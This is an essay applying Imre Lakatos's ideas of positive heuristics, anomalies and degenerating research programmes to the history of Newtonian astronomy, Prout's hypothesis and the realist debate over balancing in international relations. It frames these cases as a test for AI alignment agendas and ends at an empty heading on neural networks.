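# Do AI alignment agendas set their own problems or answer their critics? Lakatos's positive heuristic as a test

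## What is a positive heuristic, and why did Lakatos let it choose the next problem?

In the philosophy of science, a positive heuristic is the partly stated plan that members of a research programme use to decide which models to build and which problems to take up next. The term comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a philosopher of mathematics and science who fled Hungary in 1956 and became Professor of Logic at the London School of Economics. Lakatos wanted to explain why good scientists often keep working with a theory when they know of results that contradict it. He thought this could be rational, even though it looks like bad conduct, and he tried to specify the conditions under which it is.

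Lakatos first answered this question in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He gave the full answer in a long essay in Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a collection from a London colloquium. Most of his examples came from physics, but the idea spread well beyond it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), thirty-three papers cited him in the first twenty-five days of 2015, and at most ten were philosophy proper. The others covered subjects such as educational theory, international relations and clinical psychology.

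Lakatos was responding to Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that scientists should propose bold theories, try hard to refute them, and specify beforehand which results would make them give a theory up. Kuhn replied that this describes only rare episodes. He thought that scientists usually take the current theory as given and solve puzzles within it, and that when a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. Lakatos thought Kuhn was right that scientists persist with a theory despite such failures, but objected that Kuhn left no rational ground for eventually changing theories, so that the change became "a matter for mob psychology".

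He also thought the strict reading of Popper could not work. Suppose astronomers find planets around a distant radio star, measure their positions with a radio telescope, and get figures that conflict with the best theory of gravitation. The figures also depend on a theory of radio-optics, so the measurement cannot settle which of the two theories is wrong. Every important theory has also faced contrary results from the start, so a scientist who dropped theories on meeting a counterexample would soon have none left.

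### The parts of a research programme

Lakatos therefore stopped appraising single theories and appraised series of them. A research programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core*, the assumptions its researchers have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, the core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws alone predict no observation. To work out where a planet will be next month, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the bodies, the assumption that nothing else is pulling on them, and a theory of how telescopes and the atmosphere affect light. Lakatos called these further assumptions the *protective belt*, because researchers protect the core by revising them when a prediction fails.

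The *negative heuristic* is the rule that directs the damage there. A failed prediction shows only that at least one premise is false, and the negative heuristic forbids the programme's members to blame the core. Lakatos used to illustrate this in lectures with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from its predicted orbit. The Newtonian astronomer keeps the law of gravitation and proposes that a small unknown planet is disturbing the first one. He calculates its orbit and asks for a bigger telescope. If nobody finds the small planet, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite detects no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. Lakatos knew that this sounds like evasion, but each proposal predicts something nobody had reason to expect, and in the story the predictions eventually come true.

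Even observers' reports belong to the protective belt. In September 1694 Newton, who was working on the moon's motion, visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and explained how to reinterpret observations that contradicted the theory. He also taught Flamsteed a better account of how the atmosphere bends light, which Flamsteed used to correct his data.

The negative heuristic rules out one response to trouble and leaves all others open. The *positive heuristic* guides the choice among them. Lakatos described it as a "partially articulated set of suggestions or hints" for developing and refining the belt. It can be a loose picture of the world, such as the principle he suggested for Newton's programme, that the planets are roughly spherical spinning tops that attract one another. Nobody held to this principle rigidly, so Lakatos kept it apart from the hard core, which stays fixed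 even when members revise the positive heuristic.

An *anomaly* is a result that conflicts with the programme's current version. Lakatos's definition, in a footnote to the 1970 essay, is a little wider and covers any phenomenon that the members think their programme should explain. An anomaly may become an example of the programme's success if the members explain it, or drop out of the dispute if an unrelated programme does. It becomes a counterexample only when a rival programme explains it.

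A programme is *progressive* if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they do not. Lakatos called a fact new if earlier knowledge made it improbable or even ruled it out. Another white swan is not progress for someone who already believes that all swans are white. Einstein's theory of gravitation was progress over Newton's because it explained what Newton's had explained, dealt with some known anomalies, and also implied that light bends near large masses, which eclipse observations then supported. Lakatos required every new version to predict something new, but he required confirmation only now and then, so a programme can go through a long run of failed predictions without counting as degenerating.

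### Newton's sequence of models

Lakatos's main illustration of a positive heuristic is the order in which Newton built up his model of the solar system. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. In this model he derived the inverse square law from Kepler's ellipse. But the model contradicted his own third law of motion, which requires the planet to pull the sun as hard as the sun pulls the planet, so the sun could not stay fixed. He therefore let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. The problem that prompted this change came from developing the theory, not from an anomaly in the data.

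Next Newton added more planets, treating each as attracted by the sun but not by the other planets. Then he replaced the points with balls. Again no astronomer had reported a problem. He made the change because a point with mass would have infinite density, which an unstated background assumption ruled out. According to Lakatos, the difficult mathematics of extended bodies delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton then let the balls spin and worked on their wobbles. After that, he added forces between the planets and calculated how they disturb one another's orbits.

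Lakatos wrote that Newton started "to look more anxiously at the facts" only at this point. The model explained many of them well qualitatively and failed with many others, and Newton then moved on to bulging planets rather than round ones. Lakatos attributed two of the six changes in this sequence to theoretical difficulties (the fixed sun and the infinite density). He gave no separate reason for the extra planets, the spin or the forces between planets, which are simply the next items on the plan. In his account, only the change to bulging planets comes after a close look at the facts.

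Lakatos drew his conclusion from the fact that the early versions were deliberately false. Newton must have known that the sun is not a point and that, by his own law, planets attract each other. He could foresee most of the puzzles that would arise and roughly how he would deal with them. Lakatos defined a *model* as a set of conditions that scientists know they will have to replace, and roughly how. A scientist therefore learns little when an observation refutes such a model.

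The story may not fit Newton well. Lakatos admitted that his histories were reconstructions, and he reported a competing explanation of the delay. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had written that Newton's calculations disagreed with the observations, so he put the manuscript in a drawer and published only when new measurements of the earth, some twenty years later, brought the figures into agreement. If Reichenbach was right, an anomaly stopped Newton for two decades. In a footnote, Lakatos cites Paul Feyerabend's criticism of Reichenbach but provides no documents himself.

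### Who has to attend to anomalies

Just after the Newton example in the 1970 essay, Lakatos wrote that in a powerful research programme the positive heuristic determines which problems scientists rationally choose, rather than "psychologically worrying (or technologically urgent) anomalies". Scientists list the anomalies but push them aside, hoping that they will in time turn into confirmations of the programme. The only scientists who "have to rivet their attention on anomalies" are those engaged in trial and error and those working in a degenerating phase, when the positive heuristic has run "out of steam". The 1968 paper already said that scientists settle the order of research independently of the known anomalies, but it did not say which scientists may set anomalies aside and which may not.

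The word "rationally" makes the sentence a claim about good reasons, so finding a great physicist who worried about an anomaly doesn't by itself contradict it. In the parenthesis about technology, Lakatos also dismissed practical need as a reason for a theorist to choose a problem, even when someone badly needs an anomaly resolved because a machine depends on it.

Elsewhere in the essay, Lakatos gives his reasons for trusting the plan. A new programme has far more anomalies than anyone can work on, and it isn't clear which are important. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. They treated this as one of many unsolved difficulties, and it became a celebrated refutation only after Einstein's theory had explained it better. A physicist in 1880 who chose problems by their importance as anomalies would have had little reason to choose that one. A plan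 at least gives an order to work in, and each step uses the results of the one before.

Lakatos also thought that young programmes need time. Decades of theoretical work may pass before a programme yields its first new fact, and he called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold an early version to a strict test. The real obstacles in this period are often mathematical, as with Newton's extended bodies. Successful predictions keep the programme going, but if its versions stop predicting anything new, its members lose their excuse for neglecting what does not fit.

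The passage implies that scientists who *have to* attend to anomalies are either in a degenerating phase or working by trial and error. It leaves open that others attend to them by choice or by luck, so studying anomalies does not show that a group is in decline. Degeneration is the failure to predict new facts, and attention to anomalies is at most a sign of it. Lakatos's invented story of the straying planet starts from an anomaly, and every further step responds to a disappointment, yet he presented it as a model of progress. A group can also degenerate while following its own plan. The followers of Descartes kept to their plan of explaining all motion by one body pushing another and reworked Newton's gravitation in those terms, but in Lakatos's judgement they obtained no new facts by doing so.

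Lakatos hedged when he described the psychology of a failing programme. He wrote in a footnote that members of a progressive programme largely ignore anomalies. When the programme's heuristic power runs out and no rival is available, the situation "may be reflected" in an unusual hypersensitivity to anomalies and a feeling of crisis. His example was the early quantum theory of the atom that Niels Bohr began in 1913. It progressed rapidly through a planned series of models, but by the mid-1920s it lagged behind a growing number of unexplained results.

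A field that has never had a plan can show the same symptom. Lakatos distinguished *mature science*, which consists of research programmes, from *immature science*, which he called a "patched up pattern of trial and error". Researchers in a mature science can anticipate new facts and, in outline, the auxiliary theories they will need. In an immature science they meet a refutation, repair the theory, and wait for the next refutation. These repairs can even predict something new and succeed, but no common plan connects them. Lakatos had modern social psychology in mind, and relied on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had reported that many alleged research programmes in that field were chains of such repairs.

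A field whose papers mostly answer failures may therefore be old and declining, or young and without a plan. A young field may still develop one, because the hard core of a programme also takes shape slowly, through what the 1970 essay describes as a long preliminary process of trial and error. We can tell the two apart by their earlier record, since only a degenerating programme has a past in which the plan supplied the problems and some of the predictions came true.

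### Three senses of "ad hoc"

Scientists call a repair ad hoc when its only purpose seems to be to save the theory. Lakatos distinguished three complaints that the term covers, and numbered them.

| Sense | What is wrong with the change | Lakatos's example |
|---|---|---|
| ad hoc₁ | It predicts no new fact | Galileo's theory that objects on earth naturally move in circles |
| ad hoc₂ | It predicts new facts, but none of the predictions comes true | The 1924 theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, on which energy is conserved only statistically |
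| ad hoc₃ | It may predict new facts correctly, but it does not follow from the positive heuristic | Planck's radiation formula, as he first gave it in 1900 |

A case from the last years of Bohr's programme shows how small such a repair can be. The theory implied that the frequencies of certain lines in the spectra of two-atom molecules are proportional to (m+1)² − m², where m is a whole number. This equals 2m + 1, so the lines should have fallen at odd multiples of a constant, but they did not. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m+1), which changes the expression to (m+1)(m+2) − m(m+1), or 2(m+1), and so predicts even multiples. The new formula fitted the facts, but nothing in the programme had led anyone to expect it. Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc", without saying which of his numbered senses of "ad hoc" he meant.

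The first two senses of ad hoc restate the definition of progress for a single repair. Ad hoc₃ adds the requirement that the repair follow from the programme's positive heuristic. Lakatos needed this requirement because members of a programme could otherwise tack on any unrelated prediction that came true and claim progress, an objection he knew as the tacking paradox. The positive heuristic therefore helps decide whether a successful repair counts in the programme's favour, as well as which problem comes next.

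Plans sometimes change, which complicates this account. In Lakatos and Musgrave, Lakatos briefly remarks that a degenerating programme occasionally recovers because its members change the plan itself, which he called a "creative shift". One of his two cases was Bohr's programme, whose models had come to predict spectral lines that never appeared. Wolfgang Pauli explained their absence with his exclusion principle, which states that no two electrons in an atom can occupy the same state. The principle also reshaped the theory of the periodic table and predicted facts then unknown.

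The other case is the chemist William Prout's claim in 1815 that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight of about 35.5 didn't fit, and for most of a century Prout's supporters tried to purify their samples better by chemical means. Ernest Rutherford's school, and Frederick Soddy in particular, then proposed that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ physically, so that the measured weight of chlorine was an average.

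Both shifts dealt with results that had counted against the programme, and neither was part of the original plan. On the day it was published, Pauli's principle might have looked like an ad hoc₃ repair, meaning one that succeeds but comes from outside the heuristic. It proved to be more than that when physicists used it to set and solve further problems unrelated to the missing lines. A judgement that a programme has lost direction, or has merely been patched, is therefore provisional for at least some years.

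AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. An alignment agenda is a line of this research with a shared aim, shared methods and a traceable series of publications. We can ask Lakatos's question about these agendas because researchers on several of them published lists of the problems they planned to work on before they did the work, and because critics, and sometimes the researchers themselves, have published results against the agendas. A reader can compare the problems the researchers took up with both the lists and those results.

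## Do successful research programmes really ignore anomalies?

Lakatos's claim about anomalies is partly about good reasoning and partly about history. He thought great scientists had mostly behaved rationally, so he expected the record to show physicists in strong programmes setting most anomalies aside. In the 1980s a group of historians and philosophers checked many such claims against past science, and this was among those they rejected.

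### Turning philosophy into a list of testable claims

The philosopher Larry Laudan and seven colleagues published the list in *Scientific Change* (1986), two years before the main case studies. Some of the claims came from Laudan's own theory of scientific change. The list has thirty-nine numbered entries, most of them subdivided, with page references to Kuhn, Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and others.

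In *Mudança científica*, the Portuguese version of the same article, Laudan, Donovan and colleagues wrote that they thought the work necessary because philosophers had filled their books with historical examples but used them mostly as illustrations. The inventor of a theory usually chose the cases for it, and rarely went beyond five or six favourite revolutions, such as those of Copernicus, Newton and Darwin.

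To make the list, the group read the best-known theorists and wrote down every claim that could be checked against history. Where a passage allowed several readings, they kept several. They also included claims that a theorist seemed committed to but hadn't made, so they attributed some incompatible claims to the same person. They then replaced each theorist's technical terms, so that a research programme or paradigm became a "set of guiding assumptions" and an anomaly became an "empirical difficulty". They also reworded statements about what scientists should do as statements about what scientists do. They defended this step by pointing out that all these theorists thought science was rational, and so expected scientists to normally act as the theories recommend.

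Several entries bear on anomalies and the choice of problems:

| Entry | Claim, in paraphrase | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Guiding assumptions pick out certain problems, which become the only important ones in the field | Lakatos |
| 2.15(d) | Guiding assumptions give directions for replacing theories even without empirical problems | Lakatos, Laudan |
| 6.2 | Scientists are prepared to leave difficulties unsolved for years | Kuhn, Ludwik Fleck |
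| 6.4 | Scientists ignore difficulties as long as the assumptions keep predicting new phenomena | Lakatos |
| 6.5 | Scientists see difficulties as grounds for rejecting the assumptions only if they persistently resist solution | Kuhn, Lakatos |

Entry 6.4 comes closest to the 1970 passage about who has to attend to anomalies, but it makes a stronger claim. Lakatos wrote that scientists list the anomalies and push them aside. A physicist who lists an anomaly, pushes it aside for ten years and then returns to it has not ignored it.

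The case studies appeared in *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan and Laudan 1988), which Arthur Donovan edited with Larry and Rachel Laudan. In their opening chapter, the editors concluded that some claims had held up well, such as the existence and importance of large-scale theories in the physical sciences. But they thought two ideas that Lakatos relied on had no foundation: "the supposed importance of novel predictions" and "the alleged insignificance of anomalies". These conclusions challenge his definition of progress, which depends on novel predictions, as well as his account of how scientists choose problems.

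### Newton, the aether and the vortices

Dobbs (1988), in *Newton's Rejection of the Mechanical Aether*, examines an episode from the winter of 1684–85. She chose it because Newton could not have established his theory of gravitation without it. Since the 1660s he had assumed that gravity has a mechanical cause, a fine invisible fluid (the aether) that pushes bodies downwards. The followers of Descartes similarly held that a vortex of such fluid carries the planets round the sun.

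Newton abandoned this picture largely because it conflicted with the facts. A fluid dense enough to push a planet should also slow anything that moves through it. The planets show no sign of drag, and they obey Kepler's area law, under which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Comets cross the planets' paths at steep angles, and some travel in the opposite direction to the planets, yet the fluid doesn't carry them along.

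In the *Principia* (1687) Newton argued that if a spinning sphere sets a fluid turning around it, the time *T* of one revolution grows as the square of the distance *r* from the centre (*T* ∝ *r*²). Kepler had found that the planets follow *T* ∝ *r*^(3/2). Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, so a vortex that carried the earth round in one year would take 5.2², or about 27, years to carry Jupiter round. Jupiter actually takes just under 12 years, which matches Kepler's 5.2^(3/2).

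Smeenk notes in *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton’s General Scholium* that many leading natural philosophers went on thinking that only vortices could plausibly explain the motions of the planets. Another chapter of *Scrutinizing Science* covers the vortex theory between 1687 and 1713. Its defenders did not ignore the difficulties. In 1689 Leibniz proposed a vortex whose fluid circulates at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the sun. The area that a planet sweeps out in a short time is half the product of its distance from the sun, its speed around the sun and the time. In Leibniz's vortex, distance multiplied by speed is constant, so the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, as Kepler's area law requires. But if the same rule held from one planet to the next, periods would again grow as the square of the distance, and Jupiter would need 27 years to orbit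 the sun. The rule can therefore hold only within the band of fluid that a single planet crosses.

A defender of Lakatos can accept both stories. Leibniz was repairing a programme Lakatos considered degenerating, and Lakatos expected members of such programmes to worry about anomalies. Newton was leaving the mechanical aether behind, so his attention to its failures is little evidence of how he treated the failures of his own theory.

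Newtonian astronomy in its successful years is a harder case for Lakatos. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated from Newton's law of gravitation that the long axis of the moon's orbit should turn at only about half the observed rate. The discrepancy led him to propose adding a term to the law, even though the law was part of the programme's hard core. Two years later he found that he had cut off his approximation too early, and that Newton's law gave the right rate without the extra term. In the 1840s irregularities in the motion of Uranus led Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Observers in Berlin found Neptune in 1846, close to the position Le Verrier had predicted. In both cases an anomaly became a success for the programme, as Lakatos said anomalies often do, but only because somebody chose to work on it.

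Even the standard example of tolerance fits this pattern. eCampusOntario's textbook *The Laws of Scientific Change* uses the mismatch between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory, discovered in 1859, to show how readily scientific communities live with anomalies. Astronomers did keep the theory, but Le Verrier, who had found the mismatch, suggested that an unseen planet closer to the sun was causing it, and astronomers spent years looking for that planet.

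### What the critics of the project leave standing

The project soon had critics. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, compared groups of the theses with recent theoretical physics. He liked testing philosophical models against the historical record, but doubted that it could be done by confirming or refuting many separate sentences taken from a few philosophers. His own comparison suggested that the results "may be largely inconclusive".

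Separating Lakatos's remark about anomalies from the rest of his theory matters because the remark depends on his distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes. A historian who tests the remark alone still has to decide which kind of programme each scientist belonged to, and the test is circular if she decides after seeing how the scientist treated anomalies. The project also left unclear how much the failure of one thesis should count against the theory it came from.

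*Testing philosophical claims about science* argues that a case study could in principle refute a general thesis but seldom does in practice, because there are too many ways to dispute its relevance or construction. A case study cannot confirm a general thesis even in principle. The paper recommends systematic and preferably quantitative study, which *Scrutinizing Science* did not provide. Perry (2022), in the seminar handout *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, adds that all the book's cases came from the physical sciences and that each case had only one author. Perry also reports an objection from the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who held that the most useful methods in science nearly always depend on the context and content of the work. If he was right, there may be no rule about anomalies that holds for every science.

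Rewording norms as facts looks like the most serious problem for the thesis about anomalies, because Lakatos's claim was about the problems that scientists *rationally* choose. Laudan and colleagues had a partial answer, since the philosophers they were testing also insisted that their norms should fit the record of successful science. A long series of scientists who worked on anomalies, and succeeded partly for that reason, would therefore count against Lakatos.

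The editors' verdict therefore cannot tell us how often scientists in strong programmes work on anomalies, because the case studies were hand-picked, and adding more hand-picked cases would not help. The cases can still refute the flat statement that such scientists ignore anomalies, and Clairaut and Le Verrier are nearly enough to do so. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that scientists keep their central assumptions despite anomalies. Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan all accepted that claim, although it conflicts with Popper's emphasis on refutation, and the history of Newton's programme in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries supports it.

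### Prout's ocean of anomalies

Lakatos's own evidence is weaker than it looks. Apart from Newton's sequence of models, his main illustration was Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978), a posthumous collection that reprints the 1970 essay, the section on Prout is headed "a research programme progressing in an ocean of anomalies". Lakatos presents Prout as knowing that many measured weights contradicted the hypothesis and blaming impure samples.

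Lakatos takes this back in a footnote, where he admits that he has given a rational reconstruction and not the actual history. Prout denied any anomalies and put the atomic weight of chlorine at exactly 36. So he cannot be an example of a scientist who sees the anomalies, judges that they can wait, and carries on with his plan.

Prout's later supporters fit the description better. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had at first believed Prout's hypothesis, published very careful measurements and declared the hypothesis an illusion. The Swiss chemist Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac accepted the measurements but replied that imperfect methods might explain why they differed from Prout's predictions. This was the persistence Lakatos admired. But the supporters' long effort to purify their samples was itself work on chlorine and the other anomalies.

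Lakatos could answer that purification *was* the plan. Prout's followers expected impure samples to give wrong weights, and they knew roughly what to do about it. The answer is fair, but it blurs the distinction he needed between following a plan and attending to anomalies. If a programme's plan is to remove its anomalies one at a time, its members do both in the same experiment.

### Counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations*

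A few years before he wrote about research programmes, Lakatos described a subject that grows *through* its counterexamples. *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a series of articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976, is a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. They discuss Leonhard Euler's conjecture that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

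The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the table. One face is gone, so it remains to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total again stays the same.
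4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

One of the counterexamples is a picture frame with four mitred sides. Each of its four joints has 4 corners, which makes 16. Each joint also has 4 edges, and 4 more run along each side of the frame, which makes 32. Each side has 4 faces, which makes 16. So *V* − *E* + *F* = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and the conjecture is false.

One pupil wants to define "polyhedron" so that the frame no longer counts as one. Lakatos called this monster-barring, and it teaches nobody anything about polyhedra. It is more productive to find the step in the proof that fails. The frame fails at the first step, since nobody can stretch it flat after cutting out one face. The pupils turn that step into a condition, so the theorem now covers only solids that can be stretched flat in this way. Mathematicians also have a more general formula, *V*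 − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*h*, where *h* is the number of holes that run through the solid and each face is a polygon without a hole in it. It gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame. For a frame with two windows it predicts −2, which anyone can check by counting.

Here the pupils used the counterexample to decide what to work on next, and they learned from doing so. This contrasts with the later essay, though Lakatos didn't simply change his mind. Late in the dialogue the pupils stop relying on counterexamples. They start from a single polygon, join more polygons to it, and track *V* − *E* + *F* until the surface closes, which is closer to how Newton worked through a planned series of models.

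Mathematics and physics also differ in how easily a failure can be traced. Cauchy's proof lists its steps, so the pupils can find the one that the picture frame violates. A physicist with a failed prediction may have to choose between the theory, the instruments, an unknown planet and her own arithmetic. This suggests that working on an anomaly is most useful when the failure can be traced to a particular assumption, and that setting it aside makes more sense when the fault could lie anywhere.

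### Feyerabend's question about waiting

Lakatos allowed a programme to set anomalies aside while it kept predicting new facts, and he also allowed long periods without success. In "Consolations for the Specialist", his contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave, Feyerabend argued that a standard this permissive has practical consequences only if it comes with a time limit. But any limit would be arbitrary, since a programme that looks exhausted may be about to recover, and a scientist who is allowed to wait has no clear reason not to wait a little longer.

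Prout's hypothesis shows how strong the objection is. Prout published in 1815, and Soddy introduced the idea of isotopes in 1913. Under a limit of fifty or even ninety years, chemists would have had to abandon the programme too soon, but a limit of a hundred years would protect almost any programme.

Lakatos replied by separating the appraisal of a programme from advice about what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as she admits that its record is poor and that she is taking a risk. Journal editors and funding bodies may refuse to support her. On this view, we can still judge how well a programme is doing, but that judgement doesn't settle what anyone should do next. Editors and funders also have no rule for when to act, so they still face Feyerabend's question.

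Waiting also produces cases that neither of Lakatos's labels, "progressive" and "degenerating", describes well. A programme may predict nothing new for ten years because the mathematics is hard or because nobody has yet built the instrument it needs. If its members don't patch the theory in the meantime and admit where they are stuck, the programme isn't progressive, but calling it degenerating would treat an obstacle as a fault. An observer at the time may be unable to tell whether they are neglecting anomalies out of patience or denial.

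The evidence supports a weaker claim than Lakatos's. Scientists in successful programmes keep their central assumptions despite known anomalies, and they leave many of these unsolved for years. But they also choose some anomalies to work on, and a few of the greatest successes of Newton's programme began this way. Nobody in this debate counted how much of the scientists' work was on anomalies. Work on an anomaly is therefore poor evidence that a programme is failing. The outcome of that work is better evidence. Le Verrier's work on Uranus led to the discovery of an unknown planet, while Leibniz's vortex theory reproduced a law that Kepler had already found.

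## How have other fields been judged from their publications?

Historians who study Newton know how his programme turned out, but anyone who judges a living field has only what its members have published so far. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) applied Lakatos's standard to one of the main lines of research in realism, the dominant school in the study of international relations, and concluded that this research was degenerating. The *American Political Science Review* printed his article with five replies, all from scholars whose work he had criticised.

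### A law of balancing and its repairs

Realists hold that states are the most important actors in world politics and that they struggle with one another for power. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that in this struggle, states that want to survive tend to *balance* if no government stands above them, meaning they arm or ally against the strongest state. Political scientists call the opposite, joining the strongest state, *bandwagoning*. Waltz treated balancing as something close to a law, and it was one of the few clear predictions of his theory.

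Over the next fifteen years other realists produced a series of new theories about balancing. Admirers took them as proof that realism was fertile. Vasquez suspected the opposite, and since nobody had worked out how to recognise degeneration in practice, he proposed four signs of it:

1. The new version mainly introduces a concept or a redefinition that explains away contrary evidence.
2. It points to no new fact beyond that evidence.
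3. It makes no further claims, or none that has passed a test.
4. After several such changes the versions contradict one another, so that almost any result supports one of them.

The second and third signs correspond roughly to Lakatos's ad hoc₁ and ad hoc₂. The fourth applies to a whole family of theories, and Vasquez thought it crucial. He compared the family to a gambler who offers the bet "heads, I win; tails, you lose".

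Vasquez's first case was Stephen Walt's 1987 study of alliances, mainly in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Walt found that states balanced more often than they bandwagoned, as Waltz had predicted. But they balanced against the state that threatened them most, which need not be the most powerful one. Walt called his "balance of threat" a refinement of Waltz's theory. Vasquez thought it refuted the theory, because in Waltz's theory a state must guard against power even when no one is threatening it.

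In 1994 Randall Schweller argued that bandwagoning is the more common behaviour, partly by widening the term to cover any move to the stronger side, especially for gain. He also presented his theory as more realist than Waltz's, because the older realists had assumed that states want to expand, not just to be safe. Vasquez wrote that by then a realist could claim support from balancing against power, balancing against threats, or bandwagoning.

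Meanwhile, in a 1990 article, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder had dealt with the periods when European states failed to balance properly. They argued that when there are several great powers, states sometimes tie themselves unconditionally to reckless allies ("chain-ganging"), as before 1914, and sometimes leave others to stop a rising power ("buck-passing"), as in the 1930s. They said the choice depended on whether leaders believed attack or defence had the advantage. Vasquez objected that Waltz had set only two conditions for balancing, and that Europe in the 1930s met both. He also questioned their history, since Britain hesitated more about going to war in 1914 than in 1939.

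The most damaging evidence came from the historian Paul Schroeder, who reviewed European politics from 1648 to 1945. He found that states under serious threat usually hid, joined the stronger side, or tried to settle the conflict at a higher level instead of balancing. Even in the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, several states left the coalitions or changed sides, and they resisted mainly because France kept attacking them.

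Colin and Miriam Elman answered Schroeder in 1995, arguing that realist assumptions are compatible with hiding, bandwagoning and nearly everything else he had described. They conceded that the rarity of balancing was a problem for Waltz's own theory, but wanted to keep the theory until there was a better one. They also suggested widening the term "threat" to include a ruler's rivals at home. Other researchers had found that some rulers choose allies to survive domestically. This finding had counted against Waltz, but the wider definition would make it support him. Vasquez took the Elmans' answer as confirmation of his fourth sign.

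He did not accuse any of these scholars of bad work. Each had found a gap and filled it, and he thought the decline became visible only when someone read the papers together. He also limited his verdict to the research on balancing and accepted that nobody can prove degeneration by logic.

The case against Walt is weaker than Vasquez made it look. For a revised theory to count as progress, Vasquez required at minimum that it pass a test on evidence other than the evidence that prompted the revision. Vasquez himself reports that Walt also applied the balance of threat to the Cold War, where it explained why so many countries sided with the United States even though its coalition was already stronger. Those alliances were already known, so this was not a prediction in the ordinary sense. But they were separate from the Middle Eastern evidence that prompted the revision, and Vasquez gave Walt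 no credit for explaining them.

### Rivals or patches?

The most serious objection in the replies to Vasquez was that he had mistaken rival theories for successive repairs of one theory. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, wrote that disagreements among realists are a normal part of progress, not evidence of degeneration. He added that Vasquez had overlooked much of the relevant literature and that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model.

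Waltz made a similar objection about the grouping. *現實主義典範的進步或退化* (陳, 2003), a Chinese-language review of the debate, reports his point that older realists such as Hans Morgenthau treat power as an end in itself, while Waltz's own theory assumes only that states want to survive and treats power as a means. He therefore did not think a single paradigm could contain both. He also denied that failures to balance refute his theory. Economists say that competitive markets tend towards equilibrium, though they rarely find a market that has reached it, and states may feel a similar pressure towards balance. A state that ignores the pressure suffers for it. Mussolini, for example, should have balanced against Germany, but he joined Hitler and lost control of his own policy.

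On this defence, states can fail to balance for long periods while the tendency remains, so Waltz needs to specify how long a failure must last before it counts against his theory. Feyerabend had asked Lakatos the same question about degenerating programmes.

The complaint about grouping is stronger. Vasquez treated these scholars as one programme because they cited Waltz and one another, shared concepts, and mostly wanted to defend realism. But rivals also cite one another and share concepts. He attributed three assumptions to all realists: states are the main actors, domestic and international politics differ sharply, and international relations is a struggle for power and peace. These are so broad that people who hold them could easily disagree about alliances.

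His fourth sign is also unreliable on its own. In the early 1840s, one Newtonian could have blamed the irregularities of Uranus on an unseen planet, and another could have blamed faulty observations. Either of these competing explanations would have saved Newton's law. Nobody would call the programme degenerate for that, because astronomers could check each explanation separately. Contradictory versions are a bad sign only if they also predict nothing new, which the second and third signs cover.

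Some of the replies, however, make it harder to describe the theories as rivals. Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, wrote that the newer work does not disconfirm Waltz's claim about balancing. In his view, it adds features of individual states to turn a theory of international politics into a theory of foreign policy. If he is right, the newer theories are later versions in a series, and Lakatos's question about what each version newly predicted applies to them. If they are rivals instead, evidence for Walt's theory is evidence against Waltz's. Realists can choose either description, but they can't use the first to protect Waltz from the evidence and the second to escape the charge of patching.

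Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, accepted Lakatos's standard and claimed to meet it. They wrote that their argument explains more than the original theory, does so economically, contradicts nothing in its core, and has been applied successfully to new domains. The last claim matters most because readers can check it against the later applications. They also acknowledged adding leaders' perceptions to the theory. Vasquez had objected to this, arguing that beliefs belong to psychology rather than realism. Lakatos would have asked whether the addition followed from the programme's positive heuristic, and to answer that, someone would first have to write the heuristic down.

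Vasquez's four signs all concern what a repair yields. None refers to a positive heuristic, so they don't show whether realists had a plan that would have led them to study threats or perceptions anyway. Even if his verdict is correct, it doesn't show that critics had taken over the choice of problems.

### Neural networks as models of the brain

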